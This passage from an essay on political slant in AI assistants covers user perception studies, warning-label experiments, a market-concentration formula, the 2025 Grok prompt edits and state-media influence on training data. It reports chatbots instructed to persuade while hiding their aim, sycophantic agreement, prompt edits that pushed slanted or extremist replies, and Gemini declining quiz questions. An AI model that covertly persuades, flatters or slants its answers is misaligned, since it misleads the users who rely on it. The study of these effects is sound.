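A careful tone can make omissions even harder to see. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral, people saw less slant and rated the answers more highly. Harrison notes that these answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex". The content may also have become fairer, as it did in a Google model's answer on the death penalty, which gave strong arguments from both sides. But if readers judge partly by tone, a developer could train a model to sound balanced while choosing its arguments much as before.

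Two tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that an answer can include both sides and still give one of them better arguments. In the Washington Post's test, the model nearly always gave both sides, but its responses to Phan's paired requests were far from symmetrical. The tests posed different tasks, so these results don't contradict each other.

### Which way an answer leans

In the study by Stray and colleagues, 7,434 Americans stated their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated one unlabelled answer on each issue. Their approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.75 for answers that argued only for their own side and below 0.5 for answers that argued only for the other side. Balanced answers scored 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals.

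People readily recognise an answer that opposes them, but they are much less troubled by one that takes their side. On average, they rated an answer arguing only for their own position almost exactly as fair as a balanced one. They may have used "fair" to mean little more than "good", since their ratings of fairness, bias and approval rose and fell together. Even so, this casts doubt on how well people judge a single answer that they like. Democrats did recognise a leftward lean in Hall's study, but they had a second answer for comparison.

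In 2026, the default answers of the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models were all more popular with liberals than with conservatives. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, which scored 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. If those answers do lean left, conservatives are the most likely to notice and liberals the least. People with no settled view have no position from which to notice a slant, and they are also the easiest to influence.

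Readers can judge a newspaper's politics fairly well from its name, but an assistant's name can mislead users. The social network Gab says it built its assistant, Arya, with "Christian values and conservative principles". In the Washington Post's 2026 test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Elon Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. It gave more right-leaning answers than the other assistants, but still fewer than it gave left-leaning ones. The one-sided answers were not necessarily wrong, because, as The Decoder points out, the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus.

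Users would find it hard to keep track of Grok's slant. In Hall's test of models from late summer 2025, Americans judged it the furthest left of the major assistants. In the 2026 study by Stray and colleagues, liberals and conservatives liked it about equally, because it leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. In the Post's test, it took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, matching Musk's own. The three tests used different methods, so we can't tell from them how much Grok changed. But Grok users might have to relearn its slant with each version and subject, whereas newspaper readers can rely on what they know of a paper's slant for years.

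People's beliefs about an assistant's slant also depend on what they hear about it. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, Republicans and Democrats talked to the same ChatGPT model. The researchers told some Republicans that its training text leaned left and some Democrats that it leaned right. To strengthen the message, they showed others a real photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, and mentioned real donations or statements that favoured that party. Without any message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After the messages, the two groups did not differ significantly.

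### Whether noticing protects people

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much a slanted chatbot influenced people who noticed its bias and people who did not. This is limited evidence that noticing offers no protection. The experiment did not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and some may have noticed because the chatbot pushed them harder. Others may have thought about bias only when they reached the question about it. The sample was also too small to reliably detect whether noticing reduced the chatbot's influence by a quarter or even a half, since in several comparisons the whole effect of a slanted chatbot was barely distinguishable from chance.

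Experiments that assign warnings at random provide better evidence. Besides the two messages about the opposing party, DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a general notice that AI systems can be biased even though their developers try to prevent it. All participants then talked with ChatGPT, which had instructions to correct an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves.

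Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly warned some of their 3,208 American participants that people can "prompt" a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that its answers may emphasise one side. In two experiments, participants then discussed either housing or one of fifteen other political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The warning reduced how far their opinions moved by nearly half, though the pooled reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling some people which way the chatbot would argue made no further difference.

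The warning may actually have reduced persuasion by more than half. The chatbot argued against most participants' starting positions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Some of the movement that Orchinik and Rand counted as persuasion was probably this drift, which a warning can't reduce.

European law now requires developers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared that disclosure with a fuller one in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Some saw a prominent AI label, and others saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the label alone and 6.3 points with the label and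 instructions. Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI, so the label added little information.

Warnings have failed in other settings. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. But they left the conversation about as sure that they were right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to make amends. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced choices of promoted books only from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

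| What people learned beforehand | Experiment | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No meaningful change |
| AI can be biased, though developers try to correct it | DiGiuseppe and Robison | No significant change |
| ChatGPT's training text favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 23 per cent |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 28 per cent |
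| People can instruct AI to persuade, and it may be selective | Orchinik and Rand | Down 46 per cent |
| This chatbot's own instructions to persuade | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half |
| This chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | No reliable change |
| The chatbot will promote some of the books | Salvi and colleagues | No significant change |

The political warnings that worked gave people a reason to see the chatbot as an opponent. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions also reported arguing back more. A notice that AI is imperfect doesn't give people an opponent. A chatbot that takes their side or a tool that finishes their sentences doesn't either, which may be why warnings also failed in the writing experiments.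 This explanation fits the table, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the experiments differed in many ways besides the warnings.

It could also explain why naming the direction added nothing in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, since a chatbot told to persuade soon makes its position obvious. Knowing the direction might matter more when an ordinary answer leans by leaving things out, because that slant is harder to notice, but these experiments did not test that.

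People who discount a source because of its politics also discount its accurate statements. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, and 34.4 per cent of the people who had seen no message gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who had seen the strongest message.

The most effective warnings would also be false in ordinary use, when nobody has told the assistant to persuade. An accurate notice would state how slanted a particular version of the assistant is on the subject, and outsiders would have to measure that repeatedly. Harrison reports that surveys on the scale of Hall's are too expensive to run regularly. The usual notice on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is a line of small print saying that the AI can make mistakes, which resembles the general message that made no difference.

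## The number of points of control

When users seldom notice a slant, it matters how many people can introduce one. For every shaper of opinion, someone can change what the whole audience gets, but the number of such people varies a great deal, as does how much help they need before their decisions reach anyone.

### Who decides, and for how many people

England has more than 450,000 teachers in state schools. Each can slant a lesson on the minimum wage, but only for their own classes, while one education secretary decides the national curriculum. In the United States, each state sets its own standards, and about 13,000 local districts choose much of the teaching material. Teaching therefore has a few points of control at the top and many people below who can soften or ignore a central decision.

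Each newspaper has its own editor, but there are far fewer owners than editors. The Media Reform Coalition, a British campaign group, estimated in 2023 that three companies published about 90 per cent of the national newspapers sold in Britain. Many readers of these papers also get news from the BBC, which none of the three companies owns.

Search has one dominant company, Google. Fortune reported that its share of search traffic had fallen below 90 per cent, but according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's chief executive said that the number of Google searches was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years.

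ChatGPT is the largest AI assistant. OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and 1.2 billion weekly users by November. Xinhua reported that Google's Gemini app reached 1 billion users in October, but Google normally counts monthly users and OpenAI weekly ones, so the gap is wider than it looks. Google's AI Mode also had more than 1 billion monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Google therefore runs the dominant search engine, the summaries above its links, and ChatGPT's closest rival.

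Estimates of ChatGPT's market share vary widely. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that six chatbots had 76 billion website and app sessions in September 2026, more than 81 per cent of them on ChatGPT (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)). Fortune (2026), using figures from the data company Apptopia, reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent. In June, Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, also reported a share of less than half.

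The two kinds of estimate could both be right. If Apptopia counted the people who open each app, someone who uses both would count once for each, even if they opened ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini twice a week. Counting sessions gives more weight to heavy use. Neither kind covers political questions separately.

Comparing assistants with search is harder still. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, notes that the updated report dropped the comparison because it could no longer make it reliably. Adam Fry, an OpenAI executive, put the number of ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search at about a fifth of Google's searches. OpenAI has a reason to favor a high figure, and this one was reported in an automatically written news brief, DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*. Even if it is right, people still look up far more on Google.

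### What concentration does to the average

A general formula covers the earlier example of a hundred assistants with unrelated leanings, whose influences mostly cancelled out. It estimates how far the information the public receives is likely to lean overall, given the size of each source's audience and how alike the sources are.

Suppose each source has a slant score, which is zero if it is neutral, negative if it leans left and positive if it leans right. A source's score is unknown in advance, but it is typically a distance *s*, the standard deviation, from neutral. Let *w* be a source's share of the audience, as a fraction, so that all the shares add up to 1. Let *r* be the correlation between any two sources' slants, which is 0 if knowing one source's lean reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always lean the same way by the same amount.

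The audience-wide slant is the average of all the scores, weighted by audience share. Its variance, which is the square of its spread, has two parts:

- Each source on its own adds *w*² × *s*². Together the sources add *H* × *s*², where *H* is the sum of the squared shares.
- Each pair of sources adds 2 × (one share) × (the other share) × *r* × *s*². Because the shares add up to 1, all the squared shares and all the doubled products must add up to 1 as well. The doubled products therefore come to 1 − *H*, and the pairs together add *r* × (1 − *H*) × *s*².

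Adding the two parts and taking the square root gives:

**spread of the audience-wide slant = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) × *H*)**

*H* is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. They usually multiply it by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

The table shows the formula's results for some assumed cases. The four assistants have shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent unless the table lists other shares.

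| Sources | *H* | *r* | Spread of the audience-wide slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 teachers with equal classes | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01*s* |
| 10,000 teachers with equal classes | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.32*s* |
| Four assistants | 0.42 | 0 | 0.65*s* |
| Four assistants | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.94*s* |
| Four assistants with equal shares | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.92*s* |
| 100 assistants with equal shares | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.90*s* |

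If *s* is 10 points, the teachers with a correlation of 0.1 would typically leave the country's pupils about 3 points from neutral, while four assistants with a correlation of 0.8 would leave their users more than 9 points from neutral.

Even a slight similarity among teachers matters more than their number. With no correlation, the leanings of 10,000 teachers would cancel out almost perfectly. A correlation of 0.1, which similar training and textbooks could easily produce, makes the spread of their average about thirty times as large. However many sources there are, that spread can never fall below *s* × √*r*, where *s* is the spread of a single source and *r* is the correlation between sources.

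For the same reason, breaking up the largest assistant would do little if the assistants are much alike. With a correlation of 0.8, going from one firm with 60 per cent of the market to four equal firms cuts the spread by only 2 per cent, and going to a hundred equal firms cuts it by about 5 per cent. The disagreement over ChatGPT's market share also hardly matters in that case. *H* is at least 0.66 on Graphite's figures and at least 0.27 on Apptopia's. Those values would give spreads of about 0.81*s* and 0.52*s* if the assistants' slants were unrelated, but 0.97*s* and 0.92*s* with a correlation of 0.8.

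The formula treats *s* as the same for every source, but a search engine that only arranges other people's pages probably has less room to slant an answer than an assistant that writes one. It covers what people hear but not how much that changes their opinions. It also describes only the average. If half the country used a left-wing assistant and half a right-wing one, the average slant would be zero, even though the two halves might be drifting apart.

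### How alike the assistants are

The correlation between different assistants' slants matters most here, but the evidence on it is indirect. If slants follow a bell curve, two sources with a correlation of 0.1 lean the same way on about 53 per cent of questions, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. With a correlation of 0.8, they lean the same way on about 80 per cent.

Tests for a shared political lean suggest that assistants have one, though they can't settle the matter. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that Americans rated models from nearly every company as left of neutral. Hall, writing in Free Systems, calls this striking but says the models' politics may come to differ more as the market matures.

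For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025. They asked each question three times and used the most common answer. Among the five mainstream chatbots, those that answered still leaned left, as they had in earlier tests. Forced-choice quizzes are a crude test, because people rarely ask an assistant to choose from a fixed set of answers, and Gemini would not answer at all.

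Assistants also send people to politically similar sources. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, estimated the visits that 8,082 news and media sites received from five AI platforms and from ordinary search in 2025. They scored each site from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right) and averaged the scores, weighted by visits. Perplexity, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT averaged between −0.41 and −0.48, and ordinary search averaged −0.43. Claude was further left at −0.72, still a small difference on a 20-point scale. On this measure, the assistants resemble both one another and the search engine they might replace.

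Other evidence points to differences between assistants. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning argument eleven times as often as Gemini. Grok has taken conservative positions on subjects where its rivals have not. These differences are mostly of degree, or confined to a few topics. A correlation of 0.8 is a plausible guess for the broad direction of assistants' views on values, but the correlation on any one subject could be much lower. A researcher could estimate the correlation by scoring every major assistant on several hundred questions and checking whether, when one leans left on a question, its rivals do too.

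Counting brands can also overstate the number of independent sources. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has a chatbot, Truth Search, that runs on Perplexity. In the Brookings tests it cited a handful of conservative outlets in response to every question, often on unrelated subjects, but still scored as liberal on both quizzes. The owner's changes to its sources had left most of its politics the same.

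### Grok in 2025

The answers of one assistant, Grok, changed for political reasons at least three times in 2025, and a different kind of person was responsible each time.

In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer at xAI said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

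Another edit to Grok's prompt caused its "white genocide" replies. xAI said someone changed the prompt early on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Those safeguards did not restrict the company's own management. In July, xAI approved the new instructions that preceded the posts praising Hitler. It later said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours. The same month, a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." According to Brookings, a new version appeared the next day and answered that people were having too few children.

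Before 2025, the idea that an owner could change an assistant's politics overnight was mostly hypothetical. Musk then announced that he would change Grok's, and did. But the episode is better evidence of control over one answer, which Musk could change overnight, than over a whole outlook. A New York Times analysis found that Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved right between its May and July versions. Brookings found a clear move to the right on one of two quizzes, but the other still classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". Hall's study that summer also placed it on the left, so Musk had not yet made Grok consistently agree with him.

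Brookings found that Gab had made its assistant, Arya, conservative on both quizzes, but Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 per cent of the questions and sometimes scrambled the words of its replies. In the Washington Post's later test, Arya leaned left. A developer that pushes a model far from most of its training text may make it unreliable, which is some protection against a clumsy owner but less against one who wants only a modest tilt.

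### How fast an editor or a ministry could do the same

An editor can change a newspaper's line just as quickly. On 18 March 1997 the Sun, which had supported the Conservatives for nearly two decades, endorsed Tony Blair on its front page, where readers could see it. Its rivals kept their own positions.

An owner who wants many outlets to say the same thing needs more people to help. In March 2018 Sinclair, a company that owned or ran more than 170 American television stations, had newsreaders at dozens of them record almost the same script about the dangers of fake news. Some staff complained to outside reporters. Within weeks a video that played the newsreaders side by side had spread online, and millions of people could see that the words had come from head office. Sinclair could give the order in a day, but it needed hundreds of people to carry it out, and they understood what they were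 being asked to say.

School systems change much more slowly. China introduced its new politics textbooks province by province from 2004 to 2010. The British government began a review of England's curriculum in July 2024 and planned for schools to start teaching the revised version in September 2028. Authors have to write the books, examiners have to set new papers, and teachers have to read both. This gives opponents years to object, and a new government could abandon the plan before any pupil sees it.

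| | Who can decide | Whose help the decision needs | Time until the audience gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School system | A ministry or state board | Textbook authors, examiners, thousands of teachers | Years |
| Newspaper or television group | An editor for one title, an owner for all | Reporters, columnists, newsreaders | A day for one title, weeks for a group |
| Search engine | The company that ranks the pages | Some engineers, and other people's pages to rank | Hours to weeks |
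| AI assistant | The developer, or an employee with access | One person for the system prompt, a team for retraining | Minutes for the prompt, days to months for retraining |

Assistants and search engines can both be changed quickly, but a larger difference is how few people need to take part in changing an assistant. A Sinclair newsreader who disliked a script could refuse to read it or leak it, whereas only a handful of employees may see a change to a system prompt. The model will then follow the new prompt in every conversation but word its answers differently each time, which makes them harder to compare than recordings of newsreaders reading the same script.

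The Grok episodes also show a weakness in this kind of control, since users noticed each change within hours or days. They did so partly because Grok answers people in public on X. Most assistants answer in private, so users may not notice a similar change to ChatGPT as quickly.

### Control over what goes in

Developers decide how an assistant behaves, but they do not write most of the text it learns from. Anyone who can put enough text on the open web has some influence over every model that trains on it.

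Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this with China's state media in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long runs of the same wording. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. That is roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would miss most of them.

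Developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on state media text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

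Researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2, a model whose inner workings are public, on scripted articles. After just 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China was a democratic country.

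Commercial models behave as one would expect if something similar had happened to them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had been used for each. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent on questions that were not about China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models also described the government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

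Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on current models because the originals dated from 2023 and 2024. The pattern was the same, and the newer models had memorised more of the state media phrases.

No single piece of this evidence is conclusive. The experiment used a small model whose original training data contained little Chinese, which probably made it easier to shift than a commercial one. The comparison between countries is a correlation, and people in countries without a free press may write more favourably about their governments for many reasons, including fear. Still, the pieces of evidence support one another, and it now looks unlikely that state media had no influence.

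The effect is smaller for people who ask in English. The researchers found that it was strongest in Chinese and in languages with a similar script, and they expect it to be greatest in languages with little other text. Turkmen speakers therefore have more reason to worry than English speakers. But a ministry that controls its country's press can influence several companies' models at once without their permission. In the formula, this raises *r*, and more competition between developers would not reverse it.

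A government can also put pressure on developers. Trump's order on "woke AI" directed federal agencies to buy only models that met its standard of ideological neutrality, so every company that wants government contracts has the same reason to move in the same direction. By late 2025, Brookings had found no sign that mainstream assistants other than Grok had shifted right in response.

### Which newspapers an assistant reads

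An assistant's answers about recent events depend on the news sites it can reach. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-of-centre British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools and examined more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58 per cent of its answers, the Telegraph in 4 per cent, the Sun in 1 per cent and the Daily Mail in none. The BBC, Britain's most popular news source, did not appear in any of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5 per cent of the questions that produced a summary, and Perplexity for 36 per cent.

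The BBC has tried to stop AI companies using its work, while the Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. IPPR cites both as reasons for the pattern. The agreement may not fully explain the Guardian's lead, because the paper's website is also free to read and Gemini used it in 53 per cent of answers. Still, a few commercial decisions helped determine which newspapers reached users of the country's most popular assistant. IPPR has a stake in the argument because it wants AI companies to pay publishers, but others can easily repeat its counts.

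Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that each tool gave an average of 34 per cent of its journalistic citations to one brand, which was four times as prominent as the next. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used IPPR's figures to calculate each tool's HHI, a measure of concentration, and compared the results with 2017 British data on how people reached news online. All four tools were far more concentrated than search, social media or news aggregators had been, and more concentrated than going directly to news sites, the most concentrated route at the time.

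Nielsen warns that the comparison is uneven. The 2017 data mostly recorded what real people did, whereas the 2026 data came from questions that researchers made up. His calculation also used only the ten most-cited brands.

The study by Zhou and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it estimated real visits through AI tools and search in the same year. It also found that visits through AI tools were more concentrated. Search had an HHI of 57, equivalent to about 175 equally popular sites. The AI platforms ranged from 166 for Grok, equivalent to about 60 sites, to 475 for Perplexity, equivalent to about 21. The sites that the AI platforms favoured were also more reliable on average, according to an independent organisation's ratings. Most users don't follow an assistant's links, though, and data on visits don't cover the sources behind an answer when nobody clicks through.

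Publishers also influence the mix of sources. Websites can post a file that asks AI companies' software to stay away, and by December 2025 about a third of the sites in the study had at some point used one against ChatGPT. Most of these were newspapers with reliable reporting and centrist or centre-left politics. As they left, the pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable and moved to the right. Blocking Perplexity cut the visits it sent to a site by nearly half, and the lost visits went mainly to other large sites. Thousands of publishers, each protecting its own work, together made the remaining sources more concentrated.

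These figures give some reason to think that assistants differ more on the news than on values. A tool that often cites the BBC and one that never does will sometimes give different accounts of the same wage bill, even if their developers trained them on similar text.

### Competition and its limits

One reply to worries about concentration is that users can leave, and Apptopia's figures suggest that many have at least tried a rival. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) also describes ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites falling as Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity grow. ChatGPT lost a third of its share in a year, which suggests that it is not an entrenched monopoly.

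How much that helps again depends on how correlated the assistants' slants are. On Apptopia's numbers for the two largest apps, the change would cut the spread of the audience-wide slant by about a quarter if the slants were independent, but by less than 3 per cent if their correlation were 0.8. People who leave ChatGPT for Claude because it writes better code may still get answers with the same political slant.

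Competition could also reduce slant directly, because Democrats, Republicans and independents in Hall's study all rated answers that seemed to have no slant highest for quality. But users will leave over a slant only if they notice it, and someone whose assistant has stored a year of conversations loses the benefit of that history by switching.

Open-weight models are a stronger reply. Their developers let anyone download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. Once people have a copy, the developer can't change its answers overnight, as xAI did with Grok. The Nature experiment also shows that an outsider can shift such a model's politics with few resources, so a newspaper, a university or a party could have an assistant with its own outlook. That would add points of control and probably lower the correlation between assistants.

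Downloaded copies of a model, however, keep any slant the original learned from its training text. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was the most favourable to China's government in both Chinese and English. Most people also use whichever app is already on their phone, so the models in use are much less varied than the models available.

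Rival political chatbots, such as Arya and Truth Search, lean the opposite way from the mainstream assistants. Their audiences are probably too small now to affect the average. If they grew, they would offset the mainstream assistants in the formula, but only by giving conservatives and liberals different accounts of the same events, as cable news has done in America.

Television and search have also been concentrated. Three equal television networks would have an *H* of 0.33, which is between the two estimates for assistants, and the networks too gave similar accounts of the news. A search market in which one engine has a 90 per cent share is more concentrated than television or assistants. Assistants differ from the networks mainly in how quickly and quietly one person can change what they say. They differ from Google's list of links in that the developer's model writes the words.

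The United States responded to the earlier concentration with regulation. From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The reasoning was that frequencies were scarce and the market could not be relied on to air every side. The government dropped the rule in 1987, partly because viewers by then had many other sources. According to Free Systems, critics had long complained that stations met the requirement by avoiding contentious subjects. An assistant under a similar duty could also avoid such subjects, and Gemini's refusal to answer Brookings' quiz questions is an early example of this behavior.
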